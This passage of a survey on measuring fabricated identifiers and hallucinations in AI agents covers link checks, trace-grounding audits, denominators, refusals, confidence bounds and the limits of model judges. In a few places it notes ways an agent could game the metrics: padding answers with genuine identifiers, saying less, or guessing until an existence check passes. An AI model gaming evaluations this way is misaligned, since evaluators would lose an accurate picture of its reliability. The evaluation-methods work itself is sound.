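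### Dead links and invented links

There is no complete list of web addresses. A page that doesn't load may never have existed, or it may have gone offline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) separates the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The paper's program requests each address and, if the request fails, looks for an archived copy from any date. It classifies the failed address as *stale* if it finds a copy and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

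They applied this to about 23,000 addresses in answers from ten systems, all released before 2026. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not load, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy either. The split differed a good deal between systems:

| System | Did not load | No archived copy | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
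| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Google's deep research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues interpret stale links as a sign that a system searched the web using a partly outdated index. That is plausible, but a model could also reproduce a dead link from its training data. Comparing the links with the search results in the trace would show which explanation is correct.

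The true hallucination rates could be higher or lower than the ones they report, so calling the reported rates conservative lower bounds isn't quite right. The archive is incomplete, so some real pages that have gone offline have no copy and count as hallucinated, which raises the reported rates. But an invented address can pass if the website returns a page for every request, which lowers them.

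Tools themselves sometimes supply bad identifiers. In a second part of the study, Rao and colleagues collected 168,021 addresses from the records of the search tools that three newer models had used, and 8.2% did not load. An agent that copied one of these addresses would pass a trace check but fail an existence check, even though it had invented nothing.

Rao and colleagues gave the three models a link checker, *urlhealth*, that they could call while answering 435 questions. The share of addresses that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction.

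The improvement is real but somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because websites block automated requests, and the figures don't count these as failures. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 unclassified addresses from the original answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same proportion held for GPT-5.1's corrected answers, counting the dead addresses would add about two percentage points to the 0.6%.

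Such a tool removes only the invented identifiers that an existence check can detect, f(1 − g), and leaves those that happen to exist, fg. An agent that keeps guessing until one passes the check will increase the second group. After an agent has used an existence check to correct itself, the same check is a poor measure of how often it still invents identifiers.

### Both checks together: AgenticFinBench

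None of these studies compared each identifier with the trace of the run that produced it. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, November 2026) combines the two checks, but it audits factual claims, not identifiers. Its 230 financial tasks come from real requests, such as explaining how Nvidia's share price relates to its earnings. Zhou and colleagues ran the tasks on 18 configurations, each combining a model, a reasoning setting and a *harness* (the program that drives the model and gives it tools).

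One model splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out forecasts and opinions. A second model then audits every claim in two stages. In the first, it decides whether the trace supports the claim. Tool outputs, retrieved text and calculations from retrieved numbers count as support, but the agent's own reasoning does not. In the second stage it decides whether the claim is true, and searches for outside evidence if the trace is insufficient or contradictory. It may call a claim refuted only if the evidence explicitly conflicts with it. This gives four outcomes:

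| Outcome | Trace supports it? | Is it true? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | yes | any verdict | Inflation averaged 3% from 1915 to 1970. Retrieved reading notes gave this figure, but the book itself gives about 2.5%. |
| Verified but ungrounded | no | verified | The cost of capital includes both interest and the return that investors demand. |
| Unverified | no | unclear | Core property assets yield 5–5.5% when interest rates are high. |
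| Hallucinated | no | refuted | Pop Mart's shares had risen 16.6% since January. The retrieved data implied a fall of about 17%. |

The outcomes roughly match the cells of the table for identifiers, except that all grounded claims form one group and claims that nobody could settle have a separate outcome. Identifier checks also need an outcome for cases that can't be settled, such as when a website blocks the request.

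The main result is that the second stage verified between 42.72% and 91.45% of ungrounded claims, depending on the configuration. These would be false alarms if every ungrounded claim counted as a hallucination. The highest figure is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which made about 1,190 ungrounded claims. The auditor verified about 1,090 of them, left 100 open and refuted two. The percentages are minimums for false alarms, because some of the open claims are probably true as well.

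Skipping the first stage would also lose information. Of roughly 233,000 claims in total, the auditor refuted 231 that the trace supported. These inherited errors are a small share, but Gemini 4 Argon had 38 of them against about 45 hallucinations. Fixing inherited errors requires better sources, while fixing hallucinations requires a change to the model or harness.

Hallucinations made up only 0.03% to 2.38% of claims, but 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run in a harness called Pi, hallucinated only 0.62% of its claims, but it made 127 claims per answer, and 41.7% of its answers contained a hallucination. It ranked first on a score that ignored the audit, but counting the hallucinations the audit found lowered its score by 7.58 points out of 100 and moved it to fourth.

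The highest rates in both ranges call for some caution because they come from Seed-2.1-pro and DuMate, two products for which Zhou and colleagues had only partial traces. For Seed-2.1-pro, the auditor found support in the trace for less than 1% of claims, which probably reflects missing records more than the agent's behaviour. Some of its "hallucinations" may have been errors copied from a source missing from the trace. For the other 16 configurations, the highest rates were 0.92% of claims and 41.7% of answers.

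The harness had a large effect on whether claims had support in the trace. Zhou and colleagues compared three models in each of three harnesses and measured the share of claims that were verified but ungrounded. After they removed differences between questions, the harness accounted for 28.6% of the variation and the model for 8.8%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share was 12% in Pi, 17% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 47% in DSH. The other two models also had their highest share in DSH. The harnesses differed in both instructions and tools, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. But a rate of ungrounded claims or identifiers shouldn't be attributed to the model alone.

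Agents also relied more on memory for easy questions. About 36% of claims were verified but ungrounded at the two easiest levels, compared with 13% to 16% at the two hardest. But hallucinations were more common on harder questions, appearing in 12.2% of answers at the easiest level and 19.6% at the hardest. Anyone who used the ungrounded rate to estimate hallucination would have wrongly concluded that easy questions were riskier.

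The audit depends on a model judge at both stages, but the judge's verdicts were about as reliable as people's. The judge agreed with financial experts on 92.3% of the trace decisions and 91.6% of the truth decisions, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

These proportions will differ for identifiers. A model can learn from its training data what the cost of capital is, or which ticker symbol belongs to Nvidia, but it can't learn the number of a refund that a shop issued yesterday. Far fewer ungrounded private identifiers should therefore be correct memories, and a false alarm is more likely to come from a gap in the log.

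## What should the count be divided by?

Evaluators need a denominator to interpret a count of fabricated identifiers. Twelve fabrications would make an agent useless if they occurred in 50 mentions, but might be tolerable in 50,000. Evaluators can divide by mentions, distinct identifiers, tool calls, answers or whole runs, and the choice can double the rate or reverse the ranking of two agents.

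### The main rates

Most papers call a message from an agent to its user a "response". For agents, *answer* is clearer, because tools return responses too.

| Rate | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Per mention | fabricated mentions ÷ all mentions | The chance that a randomly chosen mention is fabricated |
| Per distinct identifier | distinct fabricated identifiers ÷ all distinct identifiers | The same chance, with repeats counted once |
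| Per tool call | calls with a fabricated identifier ÷ calls with any identifier in their arguments | How often a lookup or action relies on a fabrication |
| Per answer | answers with a fabricated identifier ÷ all answers | How often a user receives a fabrication |
| Per answer containing an identifier | answers with a fabricated identifier ÷ answers with any identifier | How often an answer that gives identifiers includes a bad one |
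| Per run | runs with a fabricated identifier ÷ all runs | How often a fabrication occurs somewhere in a task |

In practice, the numerator is whatever the check flags, including its false alarms.

There are two ways to combine mentions from many answers. Suppose k answers contain identifiers, and answer i has mᵢ mentions, of which fᵢ are fabricated:

- pooled rate = (f₁ + … + fₖ) ÷ (m₁ + … + mₖ)
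- average rate = (f₁/m₁ + … + fₖ/mₖ) ÷ k

The pooled rate is the rate per mention in the table. It gives every mention the same weight, so long answers dominate it. The average of the per-answer rates gives every answer the same weight, so the only mention in a short answer counts as much as all 40 in a long one.

A count of distinct identifiers also needs a scope. If a model invents the same package name in ten answers, counting within each answer gives ten distinct fabrications, but counting across the whole batch gives one. Counting within answers is usually better. Customers rarely share order numbers, but a model may invent the same one repeatedly, so a batch-wide rate can fall simply because the batch gets bigger.

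### One batch, five rates

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, and 60 of them contain identifiers. Those 60 answers have 300 mentions of identifiers and 120 distinct identifiers, counting each one once per answer. Five of the answers each contain a single mention, which is fabricated. A sixth, perhaps a long list of shipments, has 40 mentions, 7 of which are the same fabricated number. All the other identifiers are genuine.

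| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per mention (pooled) | (5 + 7) ÷ 300 | 4% |
| Per distinct identifier | (5 + 1) ÷ 120 | 5% |
| Average over answers with identifiers | (5 × 100% + 17.5%) ÷ 60 | 8.6% |
| Per answer containing an identifier | 6 ÷ 60 | 10% |
| Per answer | 6 ÷ 100 | 6% |

The average is more than twice the pooled rate because of the five short answers. They contain only 5 of the 300 mentions, but each counts as 100% in the average, and together they account for 8.3 of its 8.6 points. The long answer contains most of the fabricated mentions but adds only 0.3 points.

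Someone comparing how reliably two models copy identifiers should probably use the 5%, because it counts a mistake repeated seven times as one mistake. A shop that wants to know how many of its answers give customers a bad number needs the 6%. If the shop is deciding whether a person should review every answer that contains an identifier, the 10% is more useful, because it shows how often the reviewer would find a bad number.

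The rate per run depends on how the bad answers are spread across runs. If the batch came from 25 runs of four answers each and the six bad answers fell in six different runs, 24% of the runs gave the user a fabrication. If all six fell in two runs, 8% did.

An average of rates with different denominators is hard to interpret. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, measures the share of hallucinated claims in law, research and medicine, but the share of answers with any hallucination in coding. Scoring whole answers makes sense for code, because an answer may itself define a function that looks invented. But the benchmark then averages all four rates. DeepSeek-Reasoner had slightly lower rates than DeepSeek-Chat in all three subjects scored by claim but a higher rate in coding (74.6% against 67.8%), so its overall average was worse, at 76.8%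 against 75.8%.

### Longer answers

A low rate per identifier can still mean that many answers contain an error. If each identifier has probability p of being fabricated, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with n identifiers contains at least one fabrication is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1%, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 5% with 5 identifiers, 10% with 10, 33% with 40 and 63% with 100. So a third of answers with 40 identifiers would contain an error, even though 99% of the identifiers are right. The same effect explains how configurations in AgenticFinBench could hallucinate very few of their claims but still have a hallucination in many of their answers.

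Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) provides figures for checking it. The study tested an assistant that recommends engineering software from a list of 82 products and counted every recommended name that was not on the list. Most of those names belonged to real products, so the figures below show how the rate depends on the denominator, not how often the models invented names. The models had the list in their instructions in all these tests.

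| Model | Names per answer | Names not on the list | Answers predicted to contain one | Answers that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.8 | 5.3% | 38% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.0 | 5.9% | 39% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 11.3% | 85% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 13.3% | 93% | 91.7% |

The prediction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far too high because its errors were concentrated in certain subjects. In circuit-board design, 26.3% of its names were not on the list, but in two of the other three subjects the share was about 2%. Applying the formula to each subject separately and averaging the results gives 61%, close to the measured 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate per name was only two points higher, but a far larger share of its answers contained an error. It gave more names per answer, and its errors were spread more evenly across subjects. In the two subjects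 where Sonnet 4.5's rate was about 2%, Sonnet 4.6's rates were 10.5% and 5.2%.

The study counted each name once per answer, so repetition did not affect these figures. In an agent's run, repetition often will affect them, and one error can also lead to another. In an example from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), an assistant searches for flights to Berlin instead of Paris, then presents the result as a flight "from London to Paris". That paper uses a model judge to mark the first error as the root and the later one as propagated. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn of a conversation came back in later turns. When errors cluster, fewer answers or runs contain an error than the formula predicts. An evaluator who wants the rate per answer should therefore count the answers that contain an error.

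An agent can also lower its rate per mention by adding more good identifiers. If the agent in the batch repeated its genuine order numbers another 300 times, its rate would fall from 4% to 2% without removing any fabrications. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* calls this "denominator dilution" and also reports the average number of bad names per answer, which extra good names cannot lower.

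Two of the study's models show the effect. GPT-5.2 had a bad-name rate of 3.3% with 14.2 names per answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a rate of 5.9% with 8.0 names per answer. Both produced about 0.47 bad names per answer. GPT-5.2 had the lower rate per name, but a smaller share of Flash-Lite's answers contained a bad name.

### Answers without identifiers

Forty of the 100 answers in the batch contain no identifier, so the share of fabricated mentions in each is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The average above, 8.6%, leaves these answers out, and scoring them as zero would lower it to 5.2%.

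The same problem affects a ratio that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, applied to simulated shoppers, which are language models that play customers in conversations with a sales agent. A model judge extracts the entities that the shopper mentions in each turn and looks for support in the shopper's profile or the conversation. With H hallucinated and R grounded entities in a turn, the calculation is:

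1. Compute H ÷ (H + R) for each turn.
2. Average over the 20 turns of a session.
3. Average over the 40 sessions.

The formula gives a turn that mentions one product the same weight as a turn that mentions ten, and it has no rule for a turn that mentions none. It also divides by 20 even though a session ends as soon as the shopper buys something. If a shopper hallucinates half its entities in each of five turns and then makes a purchase, its ratio is 50% over those turns, but 12.5% if the 15 missing turns count as zeros.

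Li and colleagues measured hallucination with and without a module that makes shoppers hesitate when they have too much to choose from. With the module, the ratio fell from 0.129 to 0.109 for one simulator and from 0.255 to 0.227 for another, and rose from 0.058 to 0.062 for a third. But the module also changes how often shoppers buy, and so probably how long sessions last. If missing turns count as zeros, some of these differences may come from session length. Adding up H and R over a whole session before dividing would avoid this problem and reduce the influence of turns with a single entity.

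#### Coverage

An agent that never names an order can never fabricate an order number. Its rate per answer is 0%, which beats every agent that tries to help. The remedy is to report *coverage* beside the rate:

coverage = answers that needed an identifier and contain one ÷ answers that needed one

The evaluator has to use the task and the tool results, not the agent's answer, to decide when an identifier was needed. A customer who asks about opening hours doesn't need one, and neither does a user whose search finds nothing. In another example from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, a user asks for a paper and the lookup tool returns `found: false`. Penalising the agent for giving no identifier there would reward it for making one up.

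Suppose 15 of the 40 answers without identifiers in the batch needed one, and all 60 answers with identifiers needed them. Coverage is then 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. A more cautious agent might give identifiers in only 20 of those 75 cases and get them all right, for a fabrication rate of 0% and coverage of 27%. The first agent gave a fabricated identifier in 6 cases and only genuine ones in 54, so it helped many more customers but misled a few. Which agent is better depends on how much harm a wrong identifier does, and comparing only their fabrication rates would hide that trade-off.

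Fan and colleagues were also concerned that a model could improve its score by saying less, so they checked five randomly chosen claims from each answer in the subjects scored by claim. This prevents long answers from dominating the rate, but a model that makes only a few claims it is sure of will still do well. The number of checkable claims, which they report for some models, is a better guide to whether a model is saying less. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning produced 1,267 of a possible 1,500 claims, and 46.4% of them were hallucinated. At its highest reasoning setting, it produced 1,477 claims and the rate was 25.7%, so it didn't lower its rate by saying less.

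### Refusals

A refusal, such as "I couldn't find that order number", contains no identifier, but it also avoids a guess. Refusals belong in the denominator only if the evaluator wants to give credit for not guessing.

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models about people, businesses, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from Wikidata. One of their two hallucination rates concerns answers that don't match the subject at all, and it leaves refusals out:

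hallucination rate = answers that don't match the subject ÷ (all answers − refusals)

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than GPT-4.1, at 13.0% against 10.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4 refused 49.4% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 refused only 0.3%. As a share of all questions, Claude Sonnet 4's rate is 6.6% and GPT-4.1's is still 10.8%, so Claude Sonnet 4 does better. The published rate estimates how far to trust an answer the model has given, and the rate over all questions estimates how often someone who asks will be misled.

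Leaving out refusals also means that a model that declines the questions it finds hard is graded only on the easier ones, while a model that answers everything is graded on all of them. Even so, the published measure understates the benefit of refusing. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching answer to 38.8% of the questions. Llama refused another 31.2% and Gemma only 2.5%, and each got the rest wrong. Their published rates are 43.6% and 60.2%, but the gap is much wider when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions, at 30.0% and 58.7%.

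Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MedMemoryBench*, chose a more unusual denominator. They tested systems that store a patient's past consultations and later answer questions about them. Their hallucination rate is

wrong answers that are not refusals ÷ all wrong answers, including refusals

The hallucination rate estimates how often a system that fails will bluff instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The paper presents it as a direct measure of safety risk, but it leaves out how often the system fails. A system called ReMem looks safer than one called Letta because its hallucination rate was 60% rather than 80%, but ReMem failed more often, and each system confidently gave a wrong answer to about 41% of questions. That figure comes from multiplying each hallucination rate by the matching error rate and averaging over the five question types that have both.

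The ratio can get worse when a system improves. Suppose a system fails on 40 of 100 questions, with 20 refusals and 20 confident errors, so confident errors make up 50% of its failures. If it then correctly answers 10 of the questions it used to refuse, it has 10 refusals and the same 20 confident errors. The rate rises to 67%, although no patient receives more false information than before. Dividing fabricated identifiers by failed lookups would be the equivalent mistake, because an agent would look worse as its lookups became more reliable.

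### When the count is zero

Good agents fabricate identifiers rarely, so a test may find none at all. The true rate could still be above zero, and an upper bound shows how far above. If the true rate is p and calls are independent, the chance of seeing no fabrications in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

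An evaluator who finds no fabrications in 100 calls can rule out only rates above about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls with none.

In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent…*, a study for the 2026 ICML conference, Akash and Gupta used this kind of bound for invented tool names. Tool names are convenient to test because a program can check them against the complete list of available tools, and because every call contains exactly one, which makes the rate per call and the rate per mention the same. Five Claude models made 2,599 calls without inventing a name, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.115%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, would be 0.142%.

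Models from the Qwen3 family invented 14 names in 973 calls, or 1.4%, with a two-sided interval of roughly 0.8% to 2.4%. The rate was zero for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), reached 1.87% at 14 billion, and was zero again at 32 billion, so it did not fall steadily with size.

Akash and Gupta then added a program that intercepted each invented name and returned a structured "tool not found" message with a list of the real tools. Inventions fell from 14 to zero in 945 calls. A version of the message without the list also gave zero on the 8-billion-parameter model, and they conclude that the list is unnecessary. The shorter message may well work, but this test is weak evidence for it because it had only 253 calls. The upper bound on the invention rate is therefore 1.2%, not far below the 1.4% for the Qwen3 models without any message.

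### Calls from the same run

These bounds all assume that calls are independent. Calls in one run share a task, tools and earlier mistakes, so 2,599 calls provide less information than 2,599 runs with one call each would.

The usual solution is to resample whole runs, a method that statisticians call a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. From the R runs in the test, draw R at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear twice and others not at all.
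2. Pool the mentions in the drawn runs and compute the rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which tests ways of detecting when an agent has gone off course, resamples complete runs for this reason. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) supplements its tests on individual calls with tests that keep all the calls for a task together.

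The worked batch shows how much this can matter. If its 300 mentions were independent, the standard error of the 4% rate would be √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300), or 1.1 percentage points. If each answer came from a separate run, the standard error of a pooled rate r over M mentions would be approximately

√(Σ(fᵢ − r·mᵢ)²) ÷ M

If the remaining 255 mentions are spread evenly over the other 54 answers, this gives 2.0 points, so the interval is almost twice as wide. The answer with 40 mentions accounts for about four fifths of the sum under the square root. If that answer had contained no fabricated identifiers, the batch's rate would have been 1.7% instead of 4%.

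Repeated runs of the same task are also alike. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, found a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at one task in a pilot, and therefore resamples tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) gave each model five attempts at each of 15 tasks, and likewise grouped attempts by task in its statistical comparisons. If ρ is the correlation and each task has m attempts, treating the attempts as independent makes intervals too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With five attempts and a correlation of 0.48, that factor is 1.7. It can be larger: *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites a 2024 paper by Miller for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones researchers usually report.

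The software-recommendation study's intervals are probably too narrow for this reason. It resampled 144 answers per model and setting, but these came from only 48 prompts, each asked three times. When the instructions included the product list, the three answers to a prompt had very similar rates, so the second and third added little information. Resampling prompts instead could make the intervals up to 1.7 times as wide.

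Resampling doesn't help when the count is zero, because every resample also contains zero fabrications and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The evaluator can apply the earlier formula to runs instead of calls. If the 2,599 calls had come from 260 independent runs of about ten calls each, with no fabrications, the upper bound would be 1.1% of runs. The bound per call would lie between 0.115%, if calls within a run were fully independent, and 1.1%, if every call in a run with a fabrication contained one.

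## When does string matching flag a correct identifier, and does a model judge do better?

A count of flagged identifiers includes correct ones that the check flagged by mistake. Factual claims have the same problem. In *AgenticFinBench*, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the claims with no support in the trace were true. For identifiers, false alarms have six main causes. A model judge can avoid some false alarms because it can interpret text as well as compare strings, but it also rejects many correct values that a string search of the full log would pass.

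### Six causes of false alarms

The first cause is that software may shorten a tool response before logging it or passing it to the checker. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *ToolHACE*, a dataset for testing hallucination detectors. In one example, a tool converts a colour to red, green and blue values of 184, 147 and 115. They delete the red and blue values from the response and label 184 and 115 in the answer as hallucinated, although both match the original response. The label makes sense if the model never saw the deleted values. But if a log loses the values after the model has read them, comparing the answer with the log wrongly flags values the model copied correctly.

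A log can also start too late. Suppose a customer gives order number W1042 on Monday, and an assistant that keeps notes between conversations uses it on Thursday. A check of Thursday's log flags the number unless the log includes the notes that the software loaded. Even then, the evaluator has to find the number in Monday's conversation, because the agent wrote the notes itself.

Format changes are often easier to handle. A model may write I-5583 with a non-breaking hyphen, which looks like an ordinary hyphen but is a different character. Ivanov and colleagues convert these hyphens, curly quotation marks and similar characters to plain ones throughout their data. Other changes require some interpretation. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, and the correct argument is 17:00.

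An alias is a second identifier for the same thing. Alphabet's shares trade under both GOOG and GOOGL. When Ma and colleagues assembled wrong stock tickers for one of their tests, they had to discard 15 that belonged to the same company as the correct ticker. A list of aliases from the knowledge source keeps string matching from flagging a correct alias as wrong. But a match on the list shows only where the identifier came from, and a tool may accept one alias and reject another.

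A check that searches only the conversation will flag correct values that come from schema defaults. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asks for details of Adriel's internships without naming an organisation. The correct value for the organisation's name is "Not specified", which appears only in the tool's schema. A default warehouse code would cause the same problem in the shop.

Finally, an agent can compute a value or assemble it from parts. It might join a delivery company's web address to a shipment number to make a tracking link that no tool returned. Computed values are common in financial work. In *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that read company filings, 661 of the 2,306 values in the reference answers come from a formula. To trace a computed number, the NumTrace program compares each input with its source, then reruns the formula on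 the agent's own inputs. An evaluator can test a tracking link the same way, by finding both parts in the log and joining them again. This works only if the log records the inputs and the operation, or the evaluator can write the rule in advance.

### How many correct values have no source?

Ma and colleagues measured how often correct values lack a visible source. They studied tool-call arguments of every kind, including dates and settings as well as identifiers, in three benchmarks that specify the correct call at each step:

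- FC-RewardBench has 630 single requests, each with a correct call and a wrong call that a real model made. There are no earlier tool calls.
- ComplexFuncBench has multi-step tasks with long tool responses. Ma and colleagues took runs by 30 models and found the first step where each model's call differed from the correct one. They kept the cases in which the model had chosen the right tool but given it different values. This produced 347 correct calls and 644 wrong ones.
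- FinTrace has 2,334 correct calls for financial queries. Ma and colleagues made an equal number of wrong calls by changing one argument in each. They swapped in a ticker from another query, moved a date by one to three years, or switched between annual and quarterly reports.

A program then assigned every value, right or wrong, to one of five *derivation paths*, trying them in the order below and using the first that fit. The "shown text" is the shortened conversation that the model judges later received.

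| Path | Rule | Share of values that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The value appears in the shown text | 75% (FC-RewardBench), 82% (ComplexFuncBench), 97.5% (FinTrace) |
| History-only | It appears only in the full history | 83% (ComplexFuncBench) |
| Format | It matches the history after one change of format | – |
| Default | It equals a schema default, or a "don't care" value that the schema names | 77% (FC-RewardBench) |
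| No source | None of the above | 38% (ComplexFuncBench), 45% (FinTrace) |

The program looks for each value as a case-sensitive substring. It does not match a number inside a longer number or next to a letter, so it would not find 10 in 2010 or 10.5. It matches a string of up to three characters only if no letter or digit is next to it, but longer strings that contain letters can match inside other strings. For a list, it must find every element. For the format path, the program can ignore capitals and extra spaces, or recognise two expressions as the same date, number or true/false value. It has no rule for clock times, so it would not find a source for 17:00 in a request for "5 in the afternoon".

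The 45% for FinTrace depends on how many wrong values Ma and colleagues created, so it does not estimate how often an ungrounded value is correct in real use. They chose the wrong values by rule, mostly from outside the conversation, so nearly all of them had no source. If they had created half as many, the share of correct values would have been higher. The 38% for ComplexFuncBench has a similar problem, even though real models made the errors. Each step contributes one correct call but may contribute several different wrong ones, which makes errors look more common than they were.

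In ComplexFuncBench, 28% of the correct values (462 of 1,639) had no source, and in FinTrace the share was 29% (2,150 of 7,428). This share doesn't depend on how many wrong values a benchmark includes. A check that flagged every value without a source would catch 75% of the wrong values in ComplexFuncBench (747 of 999), but it would also flag the 28% of correct values that lack one.

Suppose such a check examined 1,000 values from an agent that gets 95% of them right. At the ComplexFuncBench rates, it would flag about 37 of the 50 wrong values and 268 of the 950 correct ones, so nearly nine out of ten flags would be false alarms. That share of false alarms should be much lower for order numbers and record keys, which agents usually copy. It may also be lower on ordinary tasks, because the ComplexFuncBench data include only steps where at least one model made an error.

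String matching flags more correct identifiers when it searches a shortened log. In ComplexFuncBench, a plain search of the shown text would also flag the 338 history-only values, 279 of which were correct.

### Model judges reject what they cannot see

A model judge can treat 17:00 and 5 in the afternoon as the same time, so it might avoid these mistakes. Ma and colleagues tested seven judges on the same values: two scoring models, CLM and Jev, that return only a probability, and five general language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each judge received the request, the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool response, and scored how likely the proposed value was to be correct.

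The judges' scores fall in very different ranges. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3-8B scored 80% of correct values above 0.002, while CLM scored 80% of them above 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each judge on each benchmark, so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 20%, so the results show which correct values a judge rejects, but not how many it would reject in practice.

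The judges disproportionately rejected values they could not see in the conversation. In ComplexFuncBench, they accepted correct history-only values at a rate 56 to 81 percentage points lower than correct visible values. History-only values were correct just as often as visible ones, so there was no statistical reason to reject them more often.

Missing text explains only part of this result. In FC-RewardBench, no text was cut and the judge could read the default in the schema, yet judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct visible values. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted 87% of correct visible values but only 51% of correct defaults.

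#### The vehicle ID

In the rental-car search from the discussion of incomplete logs, a user wanted to rent a car at Perth Airport, and the agent asked for details of vehicle 657356933. The ID was correct, but it lay beyond the part of the search response that the judges saw. Qwen3-8B scored it 0.00, CLM 0.40 and Jev 0.41, all too low for acceptance, and Qwen3.8-27B's score was also too low. A string search of the full response would have found the ID.

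#### A visible wrong value beats a hidden correct one

To test how judges behave when the source of a value is hidden, Ma and colleagues altered 257 requests from FC-RewardBench. They removed one value from each request and placed it in a list of eight items that an earlier tool call had supposedly returned. The request instead identified the right item by a property that no other item had. The right item came second on the list in one version and last in the other, where it fell beyond the 1,000 characters that the judge saw. The first item, which was wrong, was visible in both versions.

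Each judge's performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random correct value above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. Four judges reached between 91.9% and 99.9% when they could see the right item, but between 39.8% and 49.0% when it was hidden. When the hidden correct value was compared only with the visible wrong value, AUROC was between 26.7% and 39.9%, so every judge usually preferred the wrong value it could see to the correct value it couldn't.

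Three of the judges then received the full list, and their scores rose to between 98.4% and 99.9%. A string search can't distinguish the two values, because both are in the list and would pass. A judge can therefore help choose between real identifiers when it has the whole log, but it may choose the wrong one if the log is shortened.

The full history does not help judges with values that have to be worked out. In ComplexFuncBench, it made the same three judges 11 to 26 points better at separating right from wrong among history-only values. None of the three improved on values with no source, and Qwen3-8B got 14 points worse.

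### Deriving the expected value first

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, DEREF, gives part of the work to a second model:

1. The second model reads the full history, the name of the tool and its schema, but not the value that the agent proposed.
2. It writes down what the value should be and where it comes from, or says that the context doesn't determine it.
3. The judge reads this note along with its usual shortened input, then scores the proposed value.

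For the rental car, the second model wrote that the ID should be 657356933 and named the search response as its source. With that note, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.00 to 1.00, CLM's from 0.40 to 0.75 and Jev's from 0.41 to 0.68, and all four judges accepted the ID. When the right item was hidden at the end of the list, the notes raised AUROC to between 98.4% and 99.6%. AUROC improved for all 12 combinations of the four judges and three original benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points.

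Hiding the proposed value from the second model keeps that value from biasing its answer toward agreement. On ComplexFuncBench, a version that was shown the value named a wrong proposal as the expected value in 6.6% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the version that was not. Ma and colleagues read ten such errors from across the benchmarks, and in eight the wrong value was close to the right one. One was a long encoded string that, once decoded, differed from the correct one by only a character or two. Showing the value raised the average AUROC on ComplexFuncBench by 2.7 points but lowered the average on the other two benchmarks.

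Searching the history for the proposed value and showing the judge the surrounding passages is also risky, because the judge may accept a wrong value that appears in the history. Ma and colleagues tested this with 59 such values. At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, and the fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two.

With DEREF, the judge's verdict depends largely on the second model. In the alarm example, the note gave the correct time, 17:00. When Ma and colleagues changed only that value to 15:00, all four judges rejected the correct time and accepted the wrong one. The same kind of swap across ComplexFuncBench and FC-RewardBench lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points.

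The method also has difficulty in the same cases as text matching. On FinTrace, the gap in acceptance between visible values and values without a source did not shrink for three of the four judges. Ma and colleagues also did not test the strongest general-purpose models as judges, and those models might derive more values without help.

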